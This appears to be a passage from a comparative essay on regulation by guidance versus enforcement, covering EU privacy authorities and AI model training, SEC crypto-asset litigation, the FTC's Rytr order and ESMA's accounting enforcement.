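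The Garante has continued to act early. It banned DeepSeek in January 2025, and it has fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati*. In November 2026 it fined Meta's Irish company €805 million because the Facebook app had accessed photos and videos on Android phones without consent. Xinhua's *Italy fines Meta 805 mln euros over access to Android users' data* (2026) reports that the Garante based this fine on Article 122 of Italy's privacy code. That article implements the same EU directive as the French cookie rule, so the Garante can argue, as the CNIL did against Google, that it need not defer to the Irish regulator.

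### The ChatGPT taskforce

In April 2023, while the Garante was negotiating with OpenAI, the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce to coordinate the national investigations into ChatGPT. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states were looking into the service. The Polish case began when a security researcher complained that ChatGPT had invented details of his life.

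The taskforce reported 13 months later, in May 2024. It called its views preliminary because the investigations were still going on. Some of these views were useful to companies. A developer could not excuse a GDPR breach by claiming that compliance was technically impossible, or use its terms of service to make users responsible for the personal data they typed in. But the taskforce did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully.

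By then the arrangement had lost much of its purpose, because the Board had created it for a company with no lead authority and OpenAI had gained one in February. The taskforce acknowledged in a footnote that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing violations to the lead authority. Christakis thinks this may have absorbed or frozen several national investigations. Soon after the Italian fine, an official from another member state told him that their decision on OpenAI was ready and should come out very soon, but it had not appeared by March 2026.

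### Ireland's dealings with Meta and X

Meta already had its European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was its lead regulator from the start. In 2024 Meta planned to train its language models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Privacy Daily's *Early Engagement with Firms on AI Training Can Lower Privacy Risks* (2025) reports that the DPC raised several concerns and that Meta paused the plan in June. Meta did so because of the DPC's objections, though the DPC had not opened a sanction case.

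The DPC treated X, formerly Twitter, differently. In August 2024 it asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. No lead authority had used such powers over AI before, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article. X agreed to stop this processing permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training was lawful.

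X's users got protection within weeks, about as quickly as ChatGPT's users had in Italy. The two cases also share a weakness as precedents, because when a company gives in early, no judge rules on the dispute. Other developers learned that Ireland was willing to go to court, but not what lawful training would look like.

That same September the Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion. The DPC's *DPC statement on Meta AI* gave the aim as Europe-wide harmonisation and clarity on how to train and deploy AI models. Any national authority could have made the same request as soon as ChatGPT appeared.

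### What Opinion 28/2024 settles

The Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024. It covers when a model counts as anonymous, whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest, and what follows if a developer trained a model unlawfully.

Anonymity matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. A developer might argue that a trained model consists only of numerical parameters and contains no record of anyone. If that were always true, people could not use the GDPR to have their data removed from a model, although the law would still cover the collection of training data and users' conversations with the chatbot.

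The Board concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract information about people in the training data directly from it, or obtain that information through prompts, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A chatbot that gives out a private person's home address because it memorised a web page would have trouble meeting this test.

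The developer has to produce the evidence, which can include how it selected and filtered its sources, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. The Board set no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood and named no test that is always enough. Each authority has to judge the particular model, and a new extraction method could change its conclusion.

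The Board confirmed that a developer may rely on legitimate interest for both training and deployment. The developer then does not need consent from everyone whose data it uses, which would be close to impossible to get for data gathered from the web. But it must pass a three-step test. First, its interest must be lawful, precisely stated and real; the Board gave developing a conversational assistant as a possible example. Second, the processing must be necessary, so the developer must use less personal data if it could reach the same goal that way. Third, the developer must weigh its interest against those of the people affected.

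This last step depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. The Board told authorities to consider where the data came from, whether people had made it public, what relationship they had with the company, and whether they knew it was online. A developer can improve its position with safeguards, such as leaving out certain websites, giving people time to object before training starts, or filtering personal data out of the answers. The Board did not say which combination is sufficient, and it did not apply the test to ChatGPT or any other product.

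The most consequential part of the opinion dealt with unlawful training. If the developer keeps using a model that contains personal data, the authority must assess case by case how far the original breach affects the later use. If another company deploys the model, that company must reasonably check how the developer trained it. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make the model's later operation unlawful, though an authority can still punish the breach itself. In serious cases, an authority may order a developer to delete the data or even the model.

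The duty to check creates a practical difficulty. The Board suggested that a company deploying a model check whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the GDPR. A bank building a customer service tool on OpenAI's models will find no such European decision in force, because the Court of Rome annulled the only one. The annulment doesn't show that the models were trained lawfully, because the court never considered that question.

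The Board's opinion leaves out some subjects, including sensitive data such as health records. It binds no company, but national authorities must take it into account, and the Board can issue a binding decision if one of them departs from it. In Kaplow's terms it remains mostly a standard, with a list of factors that each authority applies afterwards. It did rule out some extreme positions. After December 2024 a developer could no longer safely assume that its model lay outside the GDPR, and it was no longer credible to call every model trained without consent illegal.

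### Meta resumes and Ireland keeps talking

After the opinion, Meta revised its proposal and sent the DPC new documents, and the DPC made further recommendations. Meta improved its notices and its objection process, removed some identifying details from the data and added filters to the model's output. It began training on 27 May 2025, nearly a year after the pause. Christakis writes that the new conditions "bore little resemblance to its original proposal".

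McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the DPC had not found that either Meta's or LinkedIn's training was compliant, although both companies had made changes at its request. Meta therefore carries some of the legal risk itself. In 2025 the DPC also opened a formal inquiry into X over the use of European users' posts to train Grok. Unlike the DPC's 2024 agreement with X, a formal inquiry can end in a reasoned decision.

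Most of Ireland's work on AI takes place in consultations before products launch. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, through which the Commission tries to influence product design. Between 2021 and 2025 it used this process for about 180 AI products and services, from companies including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and most of these consultations ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). A deputy commissioner told Linkomies, for *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, that AI accounts for a quarter of the Commission's contacts with companies. Generative AI makes up 79% of that quarter, or about a fifth of all contacts.

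The results can be substantial. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) revealed in its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* that several companies had planned to train models on people's private messages. They would have obtained the messages through AI agents connected to users' email or messaging accounts. The people who wrote to those users would probably never have known. The DPC told the companies that such training does not comply with the GDPR, and they committed not to do it.

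Other companies now have a clear warning, which a private conversation alone would not have given them. But the DPC did not name the companies involved or publish their commitments, so outsiders cannot check whether anyone has broken them. Nobody has tested the DPC's reading of the law in court, so if a competitor disagrees, the DPC will have to defend it for the first time in a contested case.

### Guidance without decisions

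Christakis mainly complains that European authorities have issued more and more guidance on web scraping and model training while formal decisions have almost disappeared. When he wrote in March 2026, the Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision on the launch of generative AI, and the court had just annulled it. He accepts that the talks with Meta improved its practices, but regrets the lack of a decision that sets a precedent and makes the rules clear to the rest of the market.

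His count is narrow, since it covers only final decisions about ChatGPT's launch period and leaves out the Irish court action and the Italian ban on DeepSeek. Still, the gap matters because the guidance has not produced the agreement that might make decisions unnecessary. PPC Land describes a March 2026 comparison of 19 guidelines and interventions in which authorities appeared to agree on the legal basis for AI training but had deep underlying differences. Authorities can leave such differences unresolved until they have to decide a case. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR to clarify that AI training can be a legitimate interest. If legislators adopt the change, they will settle part of the question before any court has applied the Board's test to a major chatbot.

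Formal decisions have also been vulnerable in court. Days before the ruling in Rome, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely accepted that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. The annulment of two well-known fines within a week gives authorities a reason to prefer talks, because courts cannot annul them.

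### What each route cost, and who paid

The early ban left Italian users without ChatGPT for four weeks, but it also got them and many non-users a notice and a way to object. At the time, no other European authority had obtained either from OpenAI. The later fine involved the Garante in a long investigation and a lawsuit, and it added little to the protection people already had. OpenAI paid for its lawyers and a guarantee but did not pay the fine. The Court of Rome annulled only the November 2024 decision, so the ruling does not count against the emergency order. National authorities can still take such provisional measures in urgent cases, even against a company whose lead authority is in another country.

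The shared opinion came 20 months after the Board created its taskforce. Negotiation explains only a small part of the delay, because Ireland put the question to the Board after 17 months and the Board answered about three months later. Authorities spent most of that time on separate investigations and preliminary views. An earlier opinion would have rested on weaker technical knowledge, especially about how to extract training data from a model, but the Board left the technical judgement to individual cases.

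The people most harmed were those whose data developers used in the meantime. A company can stop collecting data within days, but it cannot easily remove one person's data from a trained model. The remedy the Board described, deleting the model, is so severe that authorities will hesitate to order it for a product with millions of users. The CNIL had announced a grace period for cookies, but no European authority announced one for chatbots. Developers still got something close to one, and because it was unannounced, privacy groups had no policy to challenge in court.

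The delay also affected companies unequally. Meta presented its plans to its regulator and waited nearly a year. OpenAI had trained its first models before any European authority asked about them and kept them in service throughout. A developer comparing the two could reasonably conclude that it is safer to launch first and answer questions later. The DPC's consultations are meant to encourage the opposite.

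## US agencies that made policy through lawsuits: crypto-assets, mortgages and an AI writing tool

The US SEC did nearly the opposite of Europe's data protection authorities when it regulated crypto-assets, the digital coins and tokens traded on shared electronic ledgers called blockchains. For years it brought case after case over a question it had never answered in a general rule. In 2025 its new leaders dropped most of the cases still open, and by then the courts had settled very little.

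### Whether a token is a security

A company that offers securities, such as shares or bonds, to the American public must normally register them with the SEC and give buyers information about its finances and managers. Exchanges and brokers that deal in securities must register as well. Securities legally include "investment contracts", a term that Congress left undefined and the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946). The Howey company sold strips of a Florida orange grove together with a contract under which an associated firm tended the trees, sold the fruit and shared out the money. The Court held that an investment contract exists when people invest money in a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others.

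Some tokens clearly meet the Howey test. If a start-up sells tokens to pay for software it has not yet written, and tells buyers that the price will rise once the software works, it is raising capital much as it would by selling shares. Bitcoin, by contrast, has no company behind it whose efforts could produce a profit. Judge Stephanos Bibas discussed the cases in between in a separate opinion in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), decided by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia. One of his examples was Filecoin, a token that lets its holder rent storage space on other people's hard drives. Some people buy it to store files and others because they expect the price to go up. A token might also begin as a security and stop being one once its network runs without its founders, because any profit would no longer depend on their efforts.

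Courts also disagree about parts of the test. According to *Regulation by Enforcement*, some judges find a common enterprise only where investors pool their money and share the returns, as the orange grove buyers did. Others look for a link between each investor and the promoter. Under the loosest version of this approach, that link can exist even if the promoter gets paid when the investors lose.

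Even a firm that accepted the SEC's view could find it hard to comply. Brokers must keep "physical possession or control" of their customers' securities, and it was unclear how they could do this with an entry on a blockchain. Some exchanges consist of software that nobody runs, so there is no one to register them. The SEC eased the first problem by announcing in 2020 that until 2026 it would not bring custody cases against brokers who met certain conditions. This worked much like a grace period, but Bibas counted only one firm that had managed to register.

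### The early guidance

The SEC made its most important early statement on crypto-assets in July 2017, in a report on The DAO, an online organisation that had sold tokens giving buyers votes on which projects to fund and a share of the earnings. The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities but charged no one. Its published reasoning showed other sellers how it applied the Howey test to one set of facts. The report warned that securities law could apply to other tokens, depending on the circumstances, but gave no formula for telling which.

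In April 2019 SEC staff published a longer framework listing factors that sellers should consider. The commissioners had not adopted it.

Senior officials then made the SEC's position less clear. In June 2018 William Hinman, who headed the SEC division that oversees company filings, said in a speech that Bitcoin and Ether, the coin of the Ethereum blockchain, did not appear to be securities. In May 2021 Gary Gensler, the new SEC chair, told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at the SEC and that only Congress could really fix this. In August he said there was "a lot of clarity". A year later he said that the vast majority of the nearly 10,000 tokens on the market were securities. None of these remarks bound the SEC. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, had acknowledged in the documents for its stock market listing that such remarks were not binding.

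### The growth in cases

The SEC's first cases involving crypto, in the early 2010s, were ordinary fraud cases in which the money was Bitcoin. After the DAO report, it began to sue companies for selling unregistered tokens. One of the first was Kik, a messaging company that sold a token called Kin. A New York judge ruled for the SEC in that case in 2020. In May 2022 the SEC announced that it was nearly doubling its crypto enforcement unit, to 50 positions.

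*Regulation by Enforcement*, by Brummer, Yadav and Zaring, reports that the SEC brought 30 crypto cases in 2021, 50% more than in 2020, and another 13 by May 2023, which put it on course to exceed its 2022 total by a quarter. The figure of 30 is probably for 2022, because 13 cases in a little over four months is a rate of about 38 a year, a quarter more than 30. About 30% of the SEC's 140 crypto cases to mid-2023 were brought from late 2021 onward. The paper also cites the legal scholar Yuliya Guseva, who found that the early cases seemed designed to clarify the law and that the later ones were more scattershot.

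Some firms could get an answer from a regulator through an enforcement case. BlockFi paid interest to customers who lent it their crypto. In February 2022 it agreed to pay $100 million to the SEC and state regulators and to try to register a new version of its product. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Regulation by Enforcement: BlockFi Flips the Script* (2022) repeated the columnist Matt Levine's joke that if a start-up asked the SEC for rules on crypto lending, the SEC would think about it "in like 2036", whereas a settlement took months. The settlement was expensive and did BlockFi little good, because the company went bankrupt that November without having registered the product.

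### Ripple's split ruling

In December 2020, the SEC sued Ripple Labs, a payments company, accusing it of raising more than $1.3 billion since 2013 by selling a token called XRP without registration. Several exchanges, including Coinbase, stopped trading XRP, and its price fell by about half within days. The lawsuit was supposed to protect the investors who held XRP, but they suffered the first losses from it.

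In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, in New York, ruled separately on the ways Ripple had distributed its XRP tokens. Ripple had sold about $730 million of XRP under written contracts to hedge funds and other institutions. She held that these sales were investment contracts, because the buyers knew they were funding Ripple and expected it to make XRP more valuable. Ripple had sold a similar amount anonymously on exchanges. She held that these sales were not investment contracts, because the buyers could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller and so had no particular reason to look to Ripple for a profit. She reached the same conclusion about the tokens Ripple gave to employees and developers, who had invested no money.

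Torres rejected Ripple's fair notice defence for the institutional sales. She found the Howey test clear enough, and the SEC had brought similar cases before. She did not have to decide whether the defence would have worked for the exchange sales.

Eighteen days later Judge Jed Rakoff, of the same court, refused to follow her in a case against Terraform, the company behind a failed cryptocurrency. He thought a buyer on an exchange could rely on a promoter's public promises as much as an institution could. After two and a half years of litigation, the legal status of a token sold on an exchange depended on which judge heard the case, and only an appeals court could settle it.

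In August 2024 Judge Torres fined Ripple $125 million, after the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion, and ordered it not to break the registration rules again. Both sides appealed. The following year the SEC's new leaders agreed to accept $50 million and to ask for the order to be lifted, but Torres refused to let the parties change her final judgment by private agreement. They dropped their appeals in August 2025, before the appeals court had ruled, so the fine and the order stand. By 2023 Ripple's chief executive had put the cost of its defence at about $200 million, more than the fine.

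### Coinbase asks for rules

In July 2022 Coinbase petitioned the SEC to write rules on when a token is a security and how a crypto firm could comply. It listed practical obstacles, including the custody problem and the question of who should make disclosures for a token that no company controls. The SEC had not answered by the next spring, so Coinbase asked the Third Circuit to force a reply. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase in New York for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. In December the SEC refused the petition in a single paragraph.

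The Third Circuit ruled on that refusal on 13 January 2025. Coinbase had argued that the SEC could not keep suing crypto firms without first making rules, citing the three situations in which Justice Murphy said in *Chenery II* that an agency may decide case by case. The judges replied that Murphy had not meant the list to be exhaustive. They also held that a general complaint about unclear law does not oblige an agency to write rules. A company should instead raise a lack of fair notice as a defence when it is sued, because the court can then look at the particular token and at how far the SEC has departed from its earlier position.

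Coinbase won on the narrower point that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. The SEC had said that it disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, that it had other priorities, and that it might learn more from work already under way. The court said that any of these reasons could have been enough if the SEC had explained it, but the SEC had stated its disagreement without showing how it reached that view. The judges sent the matter back for a better explanation but declined to order new rules. The court had once ordered a workplace safety agency to make rules after it delayed action on a cancer-causing chemical for almost ten years, but Coinbase's interests were mainly economic.

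Bibas agreed with all of this but thought the SEC's lawsuits raised a serious constitutional problem. The SEC had sued Coinbase and Binance one day apart. Of the tokens listed on both exchanges, it called six securities only in the Coinbase case and three others only in the Binance case. At the hearing, the SEC's lawyer would not say whether Bitcoin was subject to securities law. Coinbase screened new tokens with a questionnaire based on the Howey test, and the SEC used the questionnaire as evidence that Coinbase knew the law. A company that had never checked its tokens would have left no such evidence. Bibas thought the SEC did not necessarily have to make a rule and could have fixed much of the problem by stating its position on crypto-assets plainly.

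### PHH and fair notice

In an earlier case, the mortgage lender PHH successfully used a fair notice defence. Home buyers with small deposits often have to pay for insurance that protects the lender. PHH referred borrowers to certain insurers, which bought reinsurance from a company that PHH owned. A 1974 law forbids payments for referring customers but allows payments for services actually provided.

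In 1997 the housing department, which then enforced the law, told another lender in a letter that such arrangements were acceptable if the reinsurance was real and the insurers paid no more than it was worth. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over enforcement in 2011 and began proceedings against PHH in 2014. An administrative judge recommended that PHH give up $6.4 million. PHH appealed within the agency, and in 2015 the CFPB's director, Richard Cordray, raised the amount to $109 million. He decided that the 1997 letter was wrong and that the law banned the payments even at a fair price, and he applied this reading to payments PHH had received from 2008 on.

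The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the order in October 2016. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the housing department had read the law correctly, and that even if the CFPB's new reading was right, the agency could not punish PHH for conduct the government had officially allowed at the time. He compared PHH to a pedestrian ticketed for crossing the street where the same police officer had told him to cross. The court also applied a three-year time limit that Cordray had thought did not apply. When the full court reheard the case in 2018, it reversed a separate ruling on the CFPB's structure but left these conclusions in place. The agency dropped the case that June, and PHH never paid the $109 million.

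The 1997 letter protected PHH, even though it was not a binding rule and had been sent to another company, because it came from the responsible agency and dealt with the same arrangement that the CFPB later punished. Crypto firms could seldom point to anything comparable. The SEC's official statements had warned them that tokens might be securities, and the reassuring statements came from individuals who did not speak for the agency.

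An agency can still correct mistaken advice. The CNIL corrected its cookie advice and gave companies time to adapt. Cordray could likewise have changed the earlier advice for future payments only. The court would still have rejected his reading, but nobody could have complained about a lack of fair notice.

### The defence of suing first

Gurbir Grewal, who ran the SEC's enforcement division from 2021 to 2024, denied that the agency was making policy through lawsuits. In *What's Past is Prologue*, Grewal (2024) argued that well-established law covered the new products and that investors were losing money in the meantime. He had made the same legal argument in a 2021 speech covered by Jim Hamilton's blog (2021), citing the Kik ruling. The judge in that case found the Howey test clear and held that the government need not "reach out and warn all potential violators". Grewal added that the SEC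 had in fact issued warnings.

The argument that the SEC had given enough warning works better against some firms than others. A start-up that sold tokens to raise money after 2017 could hardly claim surprise. Ripple began selling XRP four years before the DAO report, although the SEC's complaint alleged that Ripple's own lawyers had told it in 2012 that XRP might count as a security. The SEC's refusal to be specific did the most harm to exchanges, because knowing that some tokens might be securities did little to help an exchange that listed more than a hundred decide which to remove.

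Terraform's currency collapsed in May 2022, wiping out about $40 billion, and customers of the exchange FTX lost access to billions more that November. Both companies committed fraud, which is illegal whether or not a token is a security, and the SEC could have pursued fraud without settling the meaning of Howey. Registration might have prevented some of the harm, because registered exchanges and brokers have to keep customers' assets separate and submit to inspections. But FTX ran its main exchange from the Bahamas, and the SEC did not sue the large exchanges over registration until 2023, after most of the losses. Bibas writes that the market had grown to $3 trillion while thousands of token sales went ahead without interference. If the SEC wanted to protect investors through registration, it needed to act in 2018, when there were fewer investors and the firms were smaller.

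The third defence, that rulemaking takes years, has held up best. Gensler's successors wanted crypto rules and had the industry's support, but still took more than a year and a half to propose their first ones.

### The dropped cases and what replaced them

In March 2024, a New York judge let most of the SEC's claims against Coinbase go ahead. After the change of government in January 2025, the SEC set up a Crypto Task Force, and on 27 February it dismissed the case. It said the dismissal would help it reform its approach to crypto and did not reflect any view of the merits. The SEC gave up the right to bring the claims again and the chance for an appeals court to clarify the test. It later dropped cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance, the software company Consensys and the trading firm Cumberland, and closed several investigations.

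Firms that settled early did worse than firms that held out. Kraken paid $30 million in February 2023 to settle an SEC case over staking, a service in which customers commit their coins to help run a blockchain and receive a reward. It refused to settle a second SEC case, over its exchange, and paid nothing. Companies in other industries that can afford the lawyers could conclude that it is better to keep a disputed case going until the next election.

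In March 2026 the SEC replaced its staff's 2019 framework with an interpretation issued jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates markets in commodities such as oil and gold. This shared position sorts tokens into digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools, stablecoins (tokens whose price follows a currency such as the dollar) and digital securities. Only tokens in the last group are securities in themselves, but a seller can still make another token part of an investment contract by promising to work for the buyers' profit. Proskauer's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* notes that the list of digital commodities includes Bitcoin, Ether and XRP, the token in the Ripple case.

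The SEC took 14 months from the start of the task force to issue the interpretation, which came close to what Bibas had asked for. Mondaq's *SEC Releases Commission Interpretation on Application of Securities Laws to Digital Assets* notes that the interpretation comes from the commissioners, unlike the 2019 framework, and that the SEC has undertaken to follow it in enforcement. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns that the interpretation does not necessarily bind courts, and that some of its conclusions, including those on staking, apply only to the facts it describes. Croke Fairchild's *SEC/CFTC Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* (2026) criticises it for giving sellers a reason to withhold information that the test is meant to get to investors. A token's status depends so heavily on what the seller promises that a seller who tells buyers less before the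 sale is less likely to fall under the law.

Guidance that one set of commissioners issues, another can withdraw. Baker Donelson's *A Potential Turning Point in Crypto Regulation* attributes the shift largely to the Trump administration's favourable view of crypto. Rules and statutes are harder to reverse, and here progress has been slower:

- On 18 August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, its first set of rules written for token sales. According to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026), sellers could raise up to $5 million over four years, or up to $75 million a year under a second exemption, without full registration. The proposal does not say how exchanges and brokers should register, which was at the centre of the Coinbase case. Comments closed on 20 October, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December.
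- Congress passed the GENIUS Act on stablecoins in July 2025. The broader CLARITY Act, which would set rules for the crypto market as a whole, stalled on 15 September 2026, when a motion to take it up failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 50 (EconoTimes' *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (2026)).

Nine years after the DAO report, crypto firms have an official account of which tokens the SEC regards as securities, but a determined new chair could undo most of it.

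### The order against Rytr

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went through a similar reversal in 15 months with an AI product. Rytr sold a writing assistant that used a language model to draft emails, articles and other texts, including customer reviews. A user could enter a few words, choose a tone, and receive a review containing details the user had never supplied. The FTC said some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews.

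In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of an unfair practice and of giving its users the means to deceive consumers. The law already forbade people to post fake reviews, but it was unclear whether the maker of a general writing tool breaks the law by offering a feature that others could use to write them. Rytr agreed to an order that barred it from selling any service for generating reviews. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the order became final that December.

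Two of the five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, voted against the case. They objected that the complaint did not show that anyone had posted any of the reviews, and that a tool is not unlawful merely because someone might misuse it. A user could also have drafted an honest review with Rytr's help. The majority answered that a program that invents details about a product will mostly produce false reviews, whatever the user intends. Rytr settled, so no judge weighed these arguments.

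Ferguson became chair in January 2025. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, concluding that the complaint had not met the legal requirements for deception or unfairness and that the order burdened innovation.

FTC settlements have more influence than their legal status suggests. *Regulation by Enforcement* cites work by Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who found that companies study the agency's privacy settlements when writing their own policies, so the settlements function as a kind of case law. A developer who removed a review generator after reading the Rytr order had reason to do so in 2024, but not a year later, after the FTC set the order aside. Rytr lost a product feature for about a year, and neither decision compensated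 any consumers misled by its reviews.

The FTC unanimously adopted a general rule against fake reviews, including those written by AI, a month before it announced the Rytr case. The rule took 21 months and two rounds of public comment. It covers businesses that write, sell or buy fake reviews, so it does not settle whether the maker of a writing tool is liable. But Ferguson voted for it, and in the month his agency cancelled the Rytr order, it sent warning letters to ten companies that might be breaking the rule.

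## European accounting enforcers: discussing a case before deciding it

European accounting regulators, like the SEC, settle unclear rules through individual cases, but they usually compare views before any of them decides a question for the first time. The company's own national regulator still makes the decision. The SEC decided alone which tokens to sue over, and two judges of the same New York court then interpreted the same legal test differently.

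The rules are the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes for use in many countries. EU law has required listed companies to use them in their group accounts since 2005. About 3,800 companies on regulated markets in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) now prepare accounts under them. A body in each country, known as an enforcer, checks those accounts, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates the enforcers.

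The standards leave a lot to judgement, such as how likely a borrower is to repay or what a machine will be worth in five years. If one country's enforcer accepts a treatment that another's rejects, investors cannot compare the accounts of companies in the two countries, and companies have a reason to prefer the more lenient one.

### From a national case to the coordination sessions

The procedure is in ESMA's *Guidelines on enforcement of financial information* (2020). National enforcers meet regularly in what ESMA calls the European Enforcers Coordination Sessions. An accounting question that an enforcer brings there before deciding its case is an "emerging issue". An enforcer should bring one if any of the following applies:

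- No enforcer has decided the question before, or the sessions have never discussed it.
- The enforcers or ESMA consider it significant for the EU's internal market.
- The enforcer disagrees with an earlier decision on the same question.
- The enforcer sees a risk that companies across Europe will treat the same thing very differently.

An enforcer does not have to consult anyone about an obvious breach of a clear standard. It may also decide alone if a deadline leaves no time for discussion, though ESMA expects this to be rare.

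In 2025 enforcers discussed how companies that lease out assets such as vehicles estimate the assets' final value. Each year the company records part of an asset's cost as an expense, until only the expected final value remains. A company that assumes a high final value reports higher profits in the meantime. An enforcer with such a case sends ESMA the facts, the company's arguments and its own reasoning and conclusion. The other enforcers can then say whether they have seen the same problem and how they would decide it.

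The enforcer has to take the outcome of the discussion into account, and any other enforcer that later faces the same question should do the same. Each national enforcer still makes its own final decision. But an enforcer that wants to depart from an earlier decision or discussion should bring the question back to the sessions, so that the others can consider whether the facts justify a different result.

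Enforcers normally report their significant decisions to ESMA within three months. ESMA keeps them in an internal database, which enforcers should search before they decide a new case. ESMA also publishes a selection without the companies' names. According to *Excerpts from European Enforcers Coordination Sessions decision database*, a page by the Swedish financial regulator Finansinspektionen, these extracts are meant to make supervision more transparent and the use of IFRS more uniform.

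Some countries also let a company ask for a decision before it publishes its accounts. The company and its auditor must first settle on an accounting treatment, so that the enforcer rules on an actual case instead of writing general guidance. The enforcer normally cannot change its decision after publication. This procedure gives the company about as much notice as a regulator can offer, though only three companies used it in 2025.

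### What the enforcers did in 2025

ESMA's *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) gives the latest figures. Enforcers examined the IFRS accounts of 628 companies, or 16% of the total. They took action in 41% of the examinations they made after the accounts were published, for a total of 240 actions. In 213 of these, the company only had to correct the matter in its next accounts. Enforcers required a public corrective note in 24 cases and new accounts in three.

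Enforcers met seven times and discussed 21 emerging issues, down from 41 the year before. ESMA says the number fell because the staff who check accounts were often also busy with new sustainability reporting rules, and because enforcers had already dealt with many of the questions that IFRS raises. Enforcers also submitted 40 decisions and discussed 12 of them. By the end of the year, the database held 840 emerging issues and 1,501 decisions.

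ESMA published eight decisions that year. A company may therefore have to change its accounts because of an interpretation that enforcers agreed on years ago and never made public. That would be a serious fair notice problem if fines usually followed, but it is less serious when the company only has to change its accounting the next year.

The sustainability rules are a closer parallel to a new AI law. In 2025 large companies published their first reports under the new European standards, and enforcers examined them straight away, generally discussing cases before deciding them. Under one standard, companies report the ratio of the highest-paid person's pay to the median pay of other employees. Some companies used the chief executive's pay even when somebody else earned more, probably because a footnote mentioned the chief executive. Enforcers agreed that companies should use the highest-paid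 person's pay. The European Commission later published answers clarifying some of the questions the enforcers had discussed.

Under the old and new sustainability rules together, enforcers took action against 109 companies and almost always asked for a correction in a future report. ESMA says this took into account that companies were still learning and that the EU was revising the rules. Enforcers could therefore learn from real cases while giving companies much of the leniency of a grace period.

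### How the Interpretations Committee explains a standard

ESMA and the enforcers do not publish general guidance on applying IFRS, because that is the standard-setter's job. If they find a gap or conflicting interpretations, ESMA can refer the question to the IFRS Interpretations Committee, which works alongside the IASB. It referred the question about leased assets in April 2026.

If the Committee thinks the existing standard already contains the answer, it publishes an agenda decision explaining how the standard applies and why it will not propose a change. The Committee consults on a draft first, so that companies, auditors and regulators can object. According to a 2018 staff paper from the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent organisation, these explanations cannot add to or change the standards.

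A company may learn from an agenda decision that it has been using an accounting treatment the standard does not support. In IAS Plus' *Chair of the IFRS Interpretations Committee clarifies timing of implementing agenda decisions* (2019), the chair, Sue Lloyd, says that this alone does not make the earlier accounts an error, since the decision often provides new information. The company changes its accounting policy and has "sufficient time" to do so. In the IFRS Foundation's *Time is of the essence* (2019), she describes that time as "a matter of months rather than years".

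The mortgage lender PHH, whose regulator applied a new reading of the law to past payments, would have welcomed such a rule. The Committee can say what a standard requires without faulting everyone who had read it differently. The word "sufficient" is the weak point, because companies, auditors and enforcers have to interpret it case by case.

### Greek government bonds in 2011

In 2011 European banks and insurers held large amounts of Greek government debt that Greece was unlikely to repay in full. On 21 July European leaders proposed that private investors exchange their bonds for new ones that Greece would repay much later, which would cost the investors an estimated 21%. These companies were then preparing their accounts for the half-year to 30 June and had to decide how much of the debt to write off.

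Under IAS 39, the standard then in force, the answer depended on how a company had classified its bonds. If it intended to hold a bond until repayment, it estimated the payments it still expected to receive. If it had classified the bond as available for sale, it had to use the current market value, and if the bond was in serious trouble, the whole fall in value reduced its profit. One Greek bond due in 2019 traded at about 51% of its face value on 30 June. A bank that had bought €100 million of it at face value and classified it as available for sale would have lost about €49 million at the market price, or €21 million by the figure in the July plan.

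Companies used both figures. Royal Bank of Scotland wrote off €811 million on a disclosed holding of €1.1 billion, while BNP Paribas wrote off €535 million on €3.8 billion. The gap does not prove that either bank was wrong, because their bonds may have differed in maturity and classification. But an investor could hardly tell how much of the gap came from differences in the bonds and how much from the accounting.

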